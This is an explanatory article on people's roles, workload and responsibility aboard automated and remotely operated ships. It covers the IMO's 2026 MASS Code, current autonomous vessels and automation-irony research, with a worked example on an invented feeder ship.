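# The human element in maritime autonomy: roles, workload and responsibility on automated and remotely operated ships

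## What changes for a ship's crew when functions are automated or run from shore?

Maritime autonomy is the use of software, sensors and shore-based control to do work that a ship's crew has traditionally done. The term covers both a container vessel whose computer steers clear of traffic while an officer watches and a small survey craft that sails with nobody on it. In both cases people still help run the ship, whether from the bridge, the engine room or ashore. Specialists use "human element" to mean everything about those people that affects safety at sea: their abilities and limits, training, workload, fatigue, organisation and tools.

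The central international text is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (MASS Code), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted as a voluntary instrument in May 2026. Its terms are easier to understand after considering a ship with no autonomous functions.

### Who does what on a conventional cargo ship

The master, or captain, has overall responsibility for the ship. Under the master, the deck officers (mates) take turns as officer of the watch, running the bridge for a set number of hours. The officer of the watch follows the planned route, keeps clear of other vessels, answers the radio, and calls the master if there is fog, heavier traffic or anything that looks wrong. A lookout, usually a deckhand, watches and listens for lights, ships and hazards and reports them to the officer. The chief engineer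 is responsible for the engines, generators and pumps. Some engineers stand watches in the engine room, but on ships whose machinery can run unattended, they work by day and respond to alarms at night. Engineers on those ships have worked this way for decades, and automation now makes a similar kind of job possible for bridge officers.

A ship under way needs someone on watch around the clock. With three watches, each team typically works four hours and rests eight, twice a day. On smaller ships with only two watchkeepers, the two often alternate every six hours. Satoru Kuwahara, project director of a Japanese autonomous-ship programme, describes a typical case in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026). A coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six people for navigation, working in pairs over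 three shifts, plus a chief engineer and one other engineer. Kuwahara would have the autonomous system replace one person in each pair, leaving three people who each keep watch alone, and would move the chief engineer to a centre ashore.

### One manoeuvre, four control actions

The MASS Code divides control into four "control actions": acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A routine collision-avoidance manoeuvre involves all four.

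Suppose a ship is on a coastal passage at night. The officer acquires information from the lookout, who reports a red light off the starboard bow, and from the radar, which shows a vessel six nautical miles away. The officer then analyses the situation. Over the next few minutes the vessel's compass bearing hardly changes while its distance shrinks, so the ships are on a collision course. At a closing speed of 20 knots, they would meet 18 minutes after the first radar contact. The red light marks the other vessel's port side, so it is crossing from right to left, and the international collision regulations require the officer's ship to give way. The officer decides to turn 40 degrees to starboard and pass behind the other vessel, then acts by setting a new course on the autopilot. The bearing starts to change, which is new information, and the officer repeats these steps until the other ship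 is well clear.

In this first arrangement, the officer does the task, even though an autopilot moves the rudder. In a second, the system does some or all of the work and the officer supervises. NYK describes such a system for a car carrier due for completion in March 2026. It combines image recognition with radar analysis, shows collision risks, and plans and steers a course to avoid them. The crew can switch to manual steering at once. The officer now has to check whether the system has picked up the red light and whether a careful navigator would make the proposed turn. This requires much of the same analysis, but the officer hasn't gathered the information in the same way.

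In a third arrangement, the system runs the loop alone, and a person takes over only when it reaches a limit or fails. Kuwahara writes that in the Japanese design "the bridge is unmanned, while personnel remain on the vessel". People step in when traffic is dense, when the risk of collision rises sharply or when the system becomes unstable. In the example above, a mate might be asleep or checking cargo when the alarm sounds, with perhaps ten of the 18 minutes already gone. The mate would have to start at the first control action, on a problem that the system has just failed to solve.

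Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean treats these stages as a pipeline in a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. As automation takes over the early stages, the person's work shifts towards the end of the pipeline, but the design still requires someone to be active or on stand-by. Rødseth cautiously suggests that this shift can distance operators from the physical situation, which specialists call being "out of the loop". This problem matters most when the situation changes quickly.

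Moving a task ashore is different from automating it. A remote operator can perform all four control actions personally, through cameras and a data link, while a computer can perform all four with an officer standing beside it. The MASS Code uses "autonomous" for processes or equipment that can, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention, and defines "remote operation" as operating functions from outside the ship. For every mode of operation, the ship's documents should identify who or what performs and supervises each function, and where each of them is. Software may fill either role. People aboard and people ashore may share one watch, provided the lines of authority between them are clear.

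### Which ships count, and the limits they work within

The definitions that recur throughout the subject come from chapter 4 of the MASS Code. In slightly plainer words, they are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) | A ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction |
| Remote operations centre (ROC) | A place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions |
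| Operational envelope | The description of the whole ship's operational capabilities and limitations |
| Operational design domain | The range of conditions in which one particular system can work as intended |
| Degraded state | A deviation from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state |
| Fallback state | A predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope |

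Under the third paragraph of the Code's preamble, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. More automation alone is not enough. "Augments" is a broad word, and people could disagree about which advanced autopilots it covers. In practice, the flag state's government, which the Code calls the Administration, settles much of the question, because the Code applies to a cargo ship with such systems only where the Administration finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

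A MASS can still have a crew aboard. The International Maritime Organization wants the Code's provisions applied function by function, even where people aboard handle everything else. Navigation has four sub-functions: voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. The last of these could be automated while the ship's officers handle the other three, and this division could change between the open sea and the harbour approach.

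A design domain sets the limits of a single system, such as a camera that needs a certain amount of light. The envelope sets the limits of the whole ship and includes the design domains of all the relevant systems. Its limits can include wind, sea state, visibility, data coverage and traffic density, which the Code illustrates with a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. The envelope also contains the division of tasks between people and systems. On a plain reading, a ship whose envelope calls for an officer on the bridge no longer meets it when the officer leaves, even if every machine is working. Older papers may use these terms differently. In 2018, for example, Rødseth used "operational design domain" for the limits of the whole ship and its support systems.

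If one system leaves its design domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state and notify the crew and the remote operators. A ship may have several fallback states, and designers should assess the risk of each, because stopping in a shipping lane can be more dangerous than continuing slowly. Rødseth points out that no single condition is completely safe for a ship against every outside force. If the fallback state cannot be maintained, the crew or the ROC turns to a contingency plan.

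### What sails in 2026, and where its people sit

Norwegian operators are moving jobs ashore one at a time. The electric container ship Yara Birkeland carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik. Yara, its owner, says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. A year later it still carried a crew of three for regulatory reasons, and the company planned to cut this to two by moving the electrician to a remote operations centre (ROC) in Horten.

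The chief engineer's role was another early candidate for moving ashore. In 2024 DNV, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships), gave the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime approval in principle to locate that role in a ROC for Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese. The engineer can monitor and control the power management system, the ballast water system and the deck machinery from there. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) reports that three ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard and that one engineer ashore oversees them all. All three still have people on the bridge. Marit carries two while awaiting final approval to sail without a crew, and Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a technician in the ROC working with bridge teams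 on all three ships in a trial that began in February 2026. The partners hope to move the navigator ashore next and the captain after that.

Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre Norwegian vessel that maps the seabed and inspects pipelines, has no crew aboard. In February 2026 the Norwegian Maritime Authority gave it a trading certificate to replace its temporary permission, according to Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded* (2026). It also works in British waters, under an arrangement described in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Under the plan in Kongsberg Maritime's *Reach Remote 1 Named ‘Ship of the Year 2024’ at SMM*, the Horten ROC would control the vessel while Reach Subsea's staff operated its underwater robots from a separate centre. SINTEF puts the crew saving at 75 per cent compared with the larger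 offshore ships that such vessels replace, so a quarter as many people are still needed, and they work ashore.

Japan's programme uses bigger ships and keeps crews on them. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) lists three in service under MEGURI2040, the programme that Kuwahara directs and the foundation finances:

- Olympia Dream Seto, a passenger ferry in the Seto Inland Sea, since December 2025. The MASS Code covers only cargo ships, so this one falls outside it.
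- Genbu, a 135-metre containership on the route between Kobe and Tokyo, since January 2026.
- Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 174-metre ship for wheeled cargo that runs between Hitachi and Kushiro, whose start the foundation announced in March 2026.

These operations, which the foundation calls "crewless", still have crew aboard. According to NYK, the ferry's approval allows autonomous operation with only the crew aboard, so the system's developers no longer have to come along. A shore centre at Nishinomiya provides remote support, and *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* reports that it supported Genbu and the ferry at the same time in March 2026. The status of a fourth ship, the small containership Mikage, is unclear. At the IMO meeting that adopted the Code, the Nippon Foundation spoke of four vessels in commercial operation, but its page of 5 June still lists Mikage as waiting for certification.

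China's Zhi Fei, a container feeder about 110 metres long, entered service in April 2022. It can be operated by its crew, remotely from shore or autonomously, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026). Its operator claims a crew 30 per cent smaller, which would still leave most of the crew aboard. The Week's *Chinese container ship Zhi Fei completes world's first end-to-end autonomous operation* (2026) repeats the figure without an independent check.

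### An invented ship for the examples

The later examples use an invented ship, a coastal feeder that carries containers between a large port and several small ones, because real ships vary too much and their operators don't publish enough for one to serve as a running example. None of the figures below comes from a real ship.

The feeder has a crew of ten: a master, three mates, a chief engineer, a second engineer, three deckhands and a cook. The mates take turns on bridge watch, one at a time, working four hours on and eight off. A deckhand joins as lookout after dark. On open stretches of coast, an autonomous navigation system can perform all four control actions while the officer on watch supervises. The officer navigates in harbours and narrow channels. Ashore, one remote operator is on duty at a ROC, monitoring the ship's position and machinery, and can take over navigation after a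 handover from the bridge. Unless an example states otherwise, the operator monitors only this ship.

The feeder's envelope allows autonomous navigation only when the wind is below 30 knots, visibility is at least two nautical miles, no more than eight other ships are within six nautical miles, and an officer is on the bridge. One night, salt spray obscures a camera. The camera is now outside its design domain, but radar and the lookout compensate, so the ship continues in a degraded state and the officer has one more thing to monitor. An hour later, fog cuts visibility to one mile. The system alerts the officer, who takes over and slows down. The ship stays within its envelope because the envelope permits manual navigation in fog. If nobody had responded, the feeder would have entered its fallback state, slowing to the lowest speed at which it can still steer, keeping clear of charted shallows,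 and alerting the master and the ROC.

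## How do maritime safety codes treat the human element?

The officer on the feeder's bridge works under several sets of international rules that predate the MASS Code. These rules cover bridge layout, the officer's training and rest, company procedures and crew size. The MASS Code supplements them and leaves them in force.

### The older rules and their crew

The main maritime safety treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) of 1974. Chapter V, Regulation 15 covers bridge design, equipment and procedures, and it sets aims rather than numerical limits. Designers and owners have to help the bridge team and the pilot get a full picture of the situation, show them the status of automated functions, and avoid unnecessary work or distractions that could tire them. A display that placed the autopilot's status three menus deep would be hard to defend under this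 regulation, even though it sets no limit on menu depth.

The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) of 1978 and its code set out what seafarers must be able to do before they take up a post. They define three levels of responsibility: management (the master and chief engineer, for example), operational (the officers who stand watches) and support (ratings such as lookouts). With limited exceptions, watchkeepers must have at least ten hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. The officer in charge of a navigational watch must be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location such as the chartroom.

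The International Safety Management (ISM) Code extends further ashore, to the company that runs the ship. The company must keep a written safety management system with procedures for routine work and emergencies, defined responsibilities, and a statement that the master has overriding authority on safety. Under the Code, shore staff are managers who support the ship but don't steer it.

IMO resolution A.1047(27), from 2011, covers how many people a ship needs but gives no formula. The company proposes a crew for each ship, taking account of factors such as its size, trade and level of automation. The Administration judges the proposal and issues a minimum safe manning document, which states how many people that ship must have and with which qualifications.

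The IMO also has a human element checklist for the people who write the rules. Delegations use it to look for gaps before they approve or adopt changes to an instrument. According to Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), delegations had already applied it to an early draft of the MASS Code, and the co-sponsors wanted them to apply it again because the text had changed so much.

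All the older ship rules rest on the assumption that at least a minimum crew is on board, as the IMO acknowledges in the first paragraph of the MASS Code's preamble. This causes problems when somebody ashore does a seafarer's job. If the feeder's remote operator takes over navigation at night and the mate leaves the bridge, the ship has no officer in charge of the watch on an ordinary reading of STCW, however well the operator navigates.

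### What the scoping exercise found

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee spent about three years reviewing its treaties for problems of this kind, and finished this "regulatory scoping exercise" in 2021. Much of the difficulty was in interpreting ordinary words, such as who counts as the master or the crew of a ship with nobody aboard, and whether a remote operator is a seafarer. The committee concluded that one new goal-based instrument would be better than amending each treaty separately. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, lists the master's legal role, the responsibilities of remote operators and liability for automated decisions as the main issues that the review left unresolved.

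For the exercise, the IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with automated decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. The scale is still widely used. Schuler writes that the new framework has four levels, and Morgan (2026), also writing for gCaptain, says in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* that the Code covers all four degrees. However, the adopted text does not contain the scale and works function by function.

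The feeder would be hard to place on the old scale because its officer alternates between supervising and steering. Giving the ship a single degree of autonomy would hide this change in the officer's job, which the rules most need to cover.

### From one chapter to many

The committee set up a correspondence group in 2022 to draft the Code between meetings. Chapter 15, "Human Element", was one of the group's more developed chapters. Its goal was to ensure that human element issues involving the crew or ROC staff "are effectively addressed", which did little to help drafters decide whether an issue belonged there or in the chapters on design or management.

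In March 2025 Germany circulated a draft submission among European Union governments, seeking support before the committee's June session. Its listed co-sponsors were the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the Nautical Institute (a professional body for mariners) and the international transport workers' federation. They argued that treating the human element in a single chapter had led to difficulties and potential gaps or duplication. By then, drafters had agreed to move human-centred design and human-machine interaction to the chapter on system design, and the committee had left the labour and social conditions of remote operators to the International Labour Organization. Chapter 15 was left with manning and training, so Germany and the co-sponsors proposed renaming it to match. Their model was the Polar Code, the IMO's rules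 for ships in polar waters, which has a short, high-level chapter on the same two subjects.

The document has tracked changes and unresolved alternatives in square brackets, so it is evidence only of what its sponsors were considering in March 2025. The final Code nevertheless follows the document's plan quite closely. According to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), a working group that met from 29 September to 3 October 2025 finalised chapter 15, except for its link to STCW, and the human element provisions elsewhere. The manning chapter became chapter 14 in the text the committee adopted in May 2026.

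The table shows where the IMO put the main provisions about people and how precise each one is.

| Place in the Code | What it covers | How the standard is set |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | Minimum safe manning documents for ships and ROCs | One document per ship, and one per ship for its ROC; the Administration decides how many people |
| 8.7 | Ability of crew and remote operators to understand, supervise and override systems | "Ample time" and "sufficient information", without figures |
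| 9.2 | Design suited to users' abilities, tasks and workplace | A design approach, without a pass mark |
| 10.7 | Software that lets people interpret, check and correct a system's behaviour | "Timely" information, without figures |
| 11.2 | Company procedures, including interfaces, stress and emergencies | Company's safety management system, within the ISM framework |
| 13 | Alerts for crew and remote operators | No more than one alert per situation, if practicable |
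| 14 | Manning, training and watchkeeping | One master at a time; STCW as the minimum for qualifications |
| Annex 1, 2.4 | Task allocation summary, which should allow an evaluation of operators' workload | No method or limit |
| Annex 2, section 7 | Description of people's roles and their dealings with third parties | Detail to the Administration's satisfaction |

Because the provisions are spread out, a software developer who reads only the chapter on software, and would probably never open one on crews, will still find obligations towards the people who use the software. However, it is harder to find all the provisions. Someone who checks only chapter 14 will miss the request for a workload evaluation, which is in an annex about approval documents.

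At the session that adopted the Code, the Cook Islands' delegation objected that the draft gave too little consideration to the human element. It also asked how the IMO would secure a fair transition for seafarers whose jobs disappear, especially those from developing countries. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction. According to the IMO's report, the committee listed that proposal for the "experience-building phase", the trial period that follows adoption, so the issue was still open when the Code took effect.

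### How the wording changed

The draft submission sets the earlier chapter beside its proposed replacement, which makes it possible to follow several ideas through three versions.

| Subject | Earlier chapter 15 | March 2025 draft | Adopted Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands on remote operators | "Optimal working conditions" and ergonomics for interfaces | Interfaces should not overburden operators | Chapter 14 has no such clause; watch duties should maintain "operational attentiveness" |
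| Fatigue | No provision, according to the co-sponsors | Manning should allow for fatigue and rest | Both points kept; health and welfare added |
| Authority between ship and shore | Crew aboard override remote operators on safety (in brackets) | Clear lines of authority and responsibility | As in the draft |
| Over-reliance on automation | A danger that operators should be competent to manage | No mention | No mention |
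| Remote work as experience when renewing certificates | Administrations should consider it (in brackets) | Deleted | Administrations may consider it |

The March document itself contained two versions of the clause on overburdening. In the comparison table in annex 2, the interface "must" be considered so that the number of systems and interfaces does not overburden remote operators. In annex 1, the proposed chapter itself, "must" had become "should", and the sponsors had not yet chosen between an "excessive" and an "unsafe" number. Germany and the co-sponsors explained that the clause would make Administrations consider the interface when they decide how many operators a ROC needs. Standards for the interface itself would stay in the design chapter.

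The adopted Code keeps that link between equipment and staffing, but spreads it across three provisions. Under paragraph 5.9.6, a decision on safe manning should take account of the technology that people need for their work. Under chapter 14, it should also take account of the task allocation summary, and under annex 1, this summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' expected workload and "cognitive support". An Administration that follows all three references will consider the question that the lost clause stated in one sentence, but one that doesn't could issue a manning document without considering how many screens one person has to watch.

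"Operational attentiveness" is broader than the dropped clause and therefore harder to apply. It applies to watchkeepers on the ship as well as ashore, whereas the dropped clause covered only remote operators. It also covers the danger of too little work, since an operator who has nothing to do for six hours isn't overburdened but may well stop paying attention. Chapter 4 of the Code doesn't define the phrase, and no other provision gives a way to measure it.

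The removal of over-reliance on automation from the text is harder to defend. The earlier chapter listed what remote operators should be competent in, and the danger of over-reliance was the only item about how people tend to behave around these systems. The co-sponsors preferred general training provisions, with details to be added after some experience. That is reasonable for an untested syllabus, but it removed a known hazard that the text could have mentioned briefly without making the provisions less flexible.

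Paragraph 14.1.3 allows a broader reading of STCW's existing rule on location. An Administration may treat a ROC as a location directly associated with the bridge, like the chartroom, so that STCW's watchkeeping provisions can also apply to remote operators. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of how these centres perform to decide this. The committee kept the paragraph, but the word "may" leaves the choice to each flag state, so two similar centres could have different legal standing because their ships fly different flags.

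### Fixed limits or judgement?

The numbers in these provisions are mostly counts of documents, masters and alerts. None limits a person's workload or the number of ships one operator may watch. The IMO set an exact figure for equipment, requiring that systems be able to supply electronic logs going back at least 30 days. But its example of a traffic limit gives the number of ships only as "X", for the applicant and the Administration to fill in.

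Suppose the feeder's remote operator works alone from six in the evening to six in the morning, every night for a week. That leaves 12 hours of rest a day and 84 over the week, above the STCW minimums of 10 and 77. An inspector can confirm this from a roster in a few minutes. The roster doesn't show whether the operator is still attentive at four in the morning after an uneventful night. The Administration has to judge that from the design of the job, and another Administration could reasonably come to a different conclusion.

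The usual labels for the Code don't help much in judging how firm its requirements are. In its report on the session, the IMO describes parts I and II as prescriptive and part III as goal-based. Most of the provisions about people are in part II, yet they depend on words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "effective". Part III has some requirements that a surveyor could simply pass or fail. For instance, two places must not be able to control the ship at the same time, and both the ship and the ROC must clearly show which of them has control. A requirement can be firm without containing a number, provided two competent surveyors would give the same answer.

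Morgan's main argument for goals is that the technology is changing faster than the IMO can revise its rules, so a detailed code written now could be out of date before it becomes compulsory. There is also little experience on which to base limits. The vessels in service differ widely in size and in how their crews and shore centres divide the work, so a number chosen today might suit one vessel and be wrong for the rest. Even the dropped clause on overburdening had this weakness, because it counted systems and interfaces, and one cluttered display can be harder to work with than two clear ones.

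Numerical limits would help the officials who have to apply the rules. Some delegations told the committee that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships. An official in that position can enforce a number far more easily than a word like "ample". Commercial pressure is another reason for limits, because a company saves money on every post it removes and so has a reason to interpret "sufficient" loosely. During the same session, in a debate about new fuels for gas carriers, delegates heard that voluntary guidelines are only as effective as the rigour with which each Administration applies them. This is at least as true of guidelines on human attention, because attention is harder to inspect than a fuel tank.

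On balance, the evidence doesn't yet support a universal limit on workload or on ships per operator, but it does support asking each applicant for a figure. For example, the applicant could state the longest period an operator will monitor alone, explain how it arrived at that figure, and test it before the Administration approves it. The Administration could record the result on the Code's existing form that accompanies a ROC's certificate, which has a table of operational limitations with "human element" as one possible category. The IMO doesn't require anyone to fill in that row. If Administrations filled it in consistently, they would soon have figures from different ships to compare, and a later version of the Code could base its limits on them.

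### Status and timetable

The resolution adopting the Code invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026. Because the Code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". It covers cargo ships under SOLAS chapter I, except high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The committee also invited governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. According to Morgan, the IMO will consider passenger ships as it gains experience. Compulsory rules such as SOLAS and STCW still bind the ships they cover.

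The experience-building phase is meant to show how the Code works in practice. In May, the committee agreed to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea has proposed a three-stage plan modelled on the one for the IMO's ballast water treaty. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Several delegations asked that the phase cover the human element and the competence of masters and remote operators.

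The committee is due to consider these proposals at its 112th session in December 2026. Under the draft instructions described in the IMO's report, its working group would produce the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. The template may matter most for the human element. If it has fields for equipment failures but none for workload, missed alerts or fatigue, the IMO will have learned much less by 2028 about the people supervising the systems than about the systems themselves. The committee has also named six specialist sub-committees to help revise the text, including the one on human element, training and watchkeeping, but has not yet decided what to ask them.

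When it announced the Code, the IMO (2026) said that in 2028 it would work on a compulsory version and consider a new SOLAS chapter to bring that version into force. The committee expects to adopt the compulsory version by 1 July 2030, and it would take effect on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group accepted that the plan was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, though it may have to revisit that date.

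## Why can partial automation increase a crew's workload?

The MASS Code does not specify how to evaluate workload. A simple method is to divide the time a person's tasks require by the time available. If the feeder's officer has 45 minutes of work to do in an hour, the load is 75 per cent. Above 100 per cent, the officer has to rush some of the work or leave it undone.

The ratio ignores how demanding the work is, so a minute spent writing up the log counts the same as a minute spent working out why two instruments give different readings. The result also depends on the period chosen, because an average over a watch or a voyage hides short peaks. Even the hour with 45 minutes of work might include ten minutes in which 14 minutes of work fall due, a load of 140 per cent, and a long stretch with almost nothing to do.

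In partial automation, a system does part of a task and a person supervises it, does the rest or takes over when it fails. This can reduce the total work but still leave someone busier at the worst moment.

### Lessons from control rooms and cockpits

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms that draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody planned as a job.

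Automation often leaves the crew with the hard tasks, and losing the easy ones can make those harder. An officer who has watched a system track ships all evening may reach a busy harbour entrance without the picture of the traffic that tracking them personally would have given, and have to build it on the spot. People who take over after a long spell of watching are also out of practice, so they may misjudge their first actions and have to correct them, which adds work. Bainbridge points out that something has probably gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the operator ought to have less to do than usual.

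Researchers found a related pattern in airline cockpits. Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reports on a three-year study of crews flying the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft, at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener sums up the cockpit studies by saying that pilots do less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives, and that their total workload may rise or fall.

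Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, credit Wiener with the term "clumsy automation" for automation that tends to help in quiet periods, when there is little work to save, and to add work in busy ones. They explain the problem through what they call the escalation principle. The more trouble there is, or the faster events move, the more information people have to find, interpret and pass on. If operating the automation also takes effort, much of that effort is needed at the same time. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had already described new demands concentrated in the busiest and most critical periods, in operating rooms and control centres as well as in cockpits.

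An approach to port can take an hour or more, so a ship's officer usually has longer than a pilot to sort out a problem. But the feeder has only one officer on watch, while the 757 has two pilots who can divide the work.

### The tasks that automation adds

Before departure, one of the feeder's mates has to give the navigation system a route, the ship's draught and the limits within which it may steer. This data entry does little harm in port, where there is time to check it, but late changes cause trouble. If the port moves the pilot's boarding point half an hour before arrival, the officer has to edit the route while watching traffic and answering the radio. Wiener lists less "head-up" time near airports among the findings from the 757, meaning that pilots spent less time looking out of the window.

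Monitoring is harder to count than active tasks because it involves little visible action. If the company expects the officer to supervise the system continuously, monitoring takes up all 60 minutes of every hour, so the load never drops below 100 per cent, but the same hour may look almost empty if the company counts only active tasks, such as adjusting a setting or answering a call. A claim that automation has reduced workload therefore means little unless its author explains how they counted monitoring.

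Cross-checking means comparing the system's picture and plan with the radar, the view outside and the officer's own judgement. Bainbridge sees a contradiction when companies install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster and with more information than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If operators do work out their own answer, they duplicate the computer's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

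How much work it takes to check an automated decision depends partly on the display. In the crossing situation described earlier, the officer could quickly check the proposed turn if the system also showed the other ship's steady bearing and the rule it was applying. If the system showed only a new course, the officer would have to go back to the radar. Bainbridge recommends that where a person must check decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the person can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient.

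Each change of control between the officer and the system adds work, because the officer has to confirm who is steering, check the settings and tell anyone else who needs to know. On a coast where the number of nearby ships keeps moving between seven and ten, the feeder's limit of eight could require the officer to take over and hand back control several times an hour, even though the traffic has barely changed.

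Some systems also change mode by themselves, in response to their own logic or to outside conditions. Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally noticed such a change because the aircraft did something unexpected, and seldom from a display. One question they heard from pilots was "How did I get into this mode?" Answering it takes time, often when the aircraft or ship is already off its intended path.

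Somebody has to notice each alert, understand it and decide whether it matters. Alerts are meant to save the officer from having to watch everything, but the officer does not choose when they arrive. Woods and Sarter paraphrase another pilot's complaint as "Stop interrupting me while I am busy."

Faults become harder to find because more equipment can fail. A strange echo on the display might be a boat, a wave, a dirty sensor or a software error. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. If one of the feeder's two propellers gradually loses thrust, the autopilot keeps the ship on course by applying a little more rudder every few minutes, and the officer sees a steady heading until there is no rudder left to apply. A helmsman would probably have felt the ship pulling to one side much earlier.

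Engineers and deckhands do most of the maintenance, which includes washing salt off the cameras, testing the back-up sensors and installing new software, usually during a port call that is already busy. In *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southern Denmark, Eriksen (2021) used maintenance plans and working-time records from conventional ships and identified maintenance as a poor candidate for automation. Eriksen also found that duplicate machinery makes a breakdown less likely, but the duplicates need servicing too.

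The ROC is one more party for the bridge team to talk to. A remote operator who sees an alert will naturally call to ask about it while the officer is dealing with the cause. The shore team can also take work off the crew, for example by following up a machinery alarm. Whether the bridge team gains or loses time depends on what the two teams have agreed in advance about who calls whom, and when.

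### Two hours on the feeder

The table applies this to two hours on the invented feeder. The approach hour starts in open coastal water with the system steering and ends in the harbour channel with the officer navigating. The figures count only active tasks, and the officer spends the remaining time watching.

| Officer's active work, in minutes | Harbour-approach hour | Open-sea hour |
|---|---|---|
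| Before automation | 53 | 30 |
| Position checks, traffic tracking and steering taken over by the system | −12 | −18 |
| Data entry and set-up | +3 | 0 |
| Cross-checking | +5 | +2 |
| Mode changes and handover | +3 | 0 |
| Alerts and fault-finding | +4 | 0 |
| Calls with the ROC | +2 | +1 |
| After automation | 58 | 15 |
| Load before and after | 88%, then 97% | 50%, then 25% |

Over the two hours together, the officer's work drops from 83 minutes to 73, and the average load from 69 per cent to 61. The average doesn't show that the officer's spare time in the approach hour has shrunk from seven minutes to two. If the harbour authority calls during that hour with a query that takes five minutes to resolve, the officer has 58 minutes of work under the old arrangement but 63 under the new one, which is more than fits in the hour.

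### When there is too little to do

During the open-sea hour, a load of 25 per cent leaves the officer 45 minutes with nothing to do except watch a system that nearly always works. Specialists call this underload, and it can weaken attention just as too much work can.

Bainbridge relies on experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, and on later ones like them, to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The feeder's mates stand watch for four hours. Their work is more varied than staring at one display, with radio calls, passing ships and a lookout to talk to at night, so they can still be useful after the first half hour. But a company shouldn't count on the officer to spot a rare, silent failure three hours into an uneventful watch.

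An alarm can take over the job of watching for faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a written log is a traditional way to hold operators' attention, but they can copy down numbers without taking them in. Making the system fail more often would give them something to catch, but they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge describes a job that consists only of monitoring as both very boring and very responsible. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

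Research on automated cars describes the same decline. *The potential mental health effects of remote control* (Tam, Hopcraft and colleagues, 2021) reports that drivers whose workload drops too far can develop "passive fatigue", perform worse and become easier to distract. It also cites evidence that moderate stress is good for seafarers' productivity and health. The paper focuses mainly on the work that automation leaves to people. Current systems can take over the calm parts of a voyage but still rely on people for the complicated ones, so a remote crew looking after several ships might go from one difficult situation to the next without the quiet spells in which seafarers now recover. This is a hypothesis, since the article is conceptual and does not report observations from a control centre.

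The two dangers can affect the same person within minutes. The feeder's mate spends three open-sea hours at 25 per cent load, then an approach hour at 97 per cent. If the mate navigated personally for half of each open-sea hour, the load in those hours would rise to about 38 per cent, based on the table's figures. This would save less labour but keep the officer more alert. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of hands-on control in every control-room shift.

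### Evidence from ships' bridges

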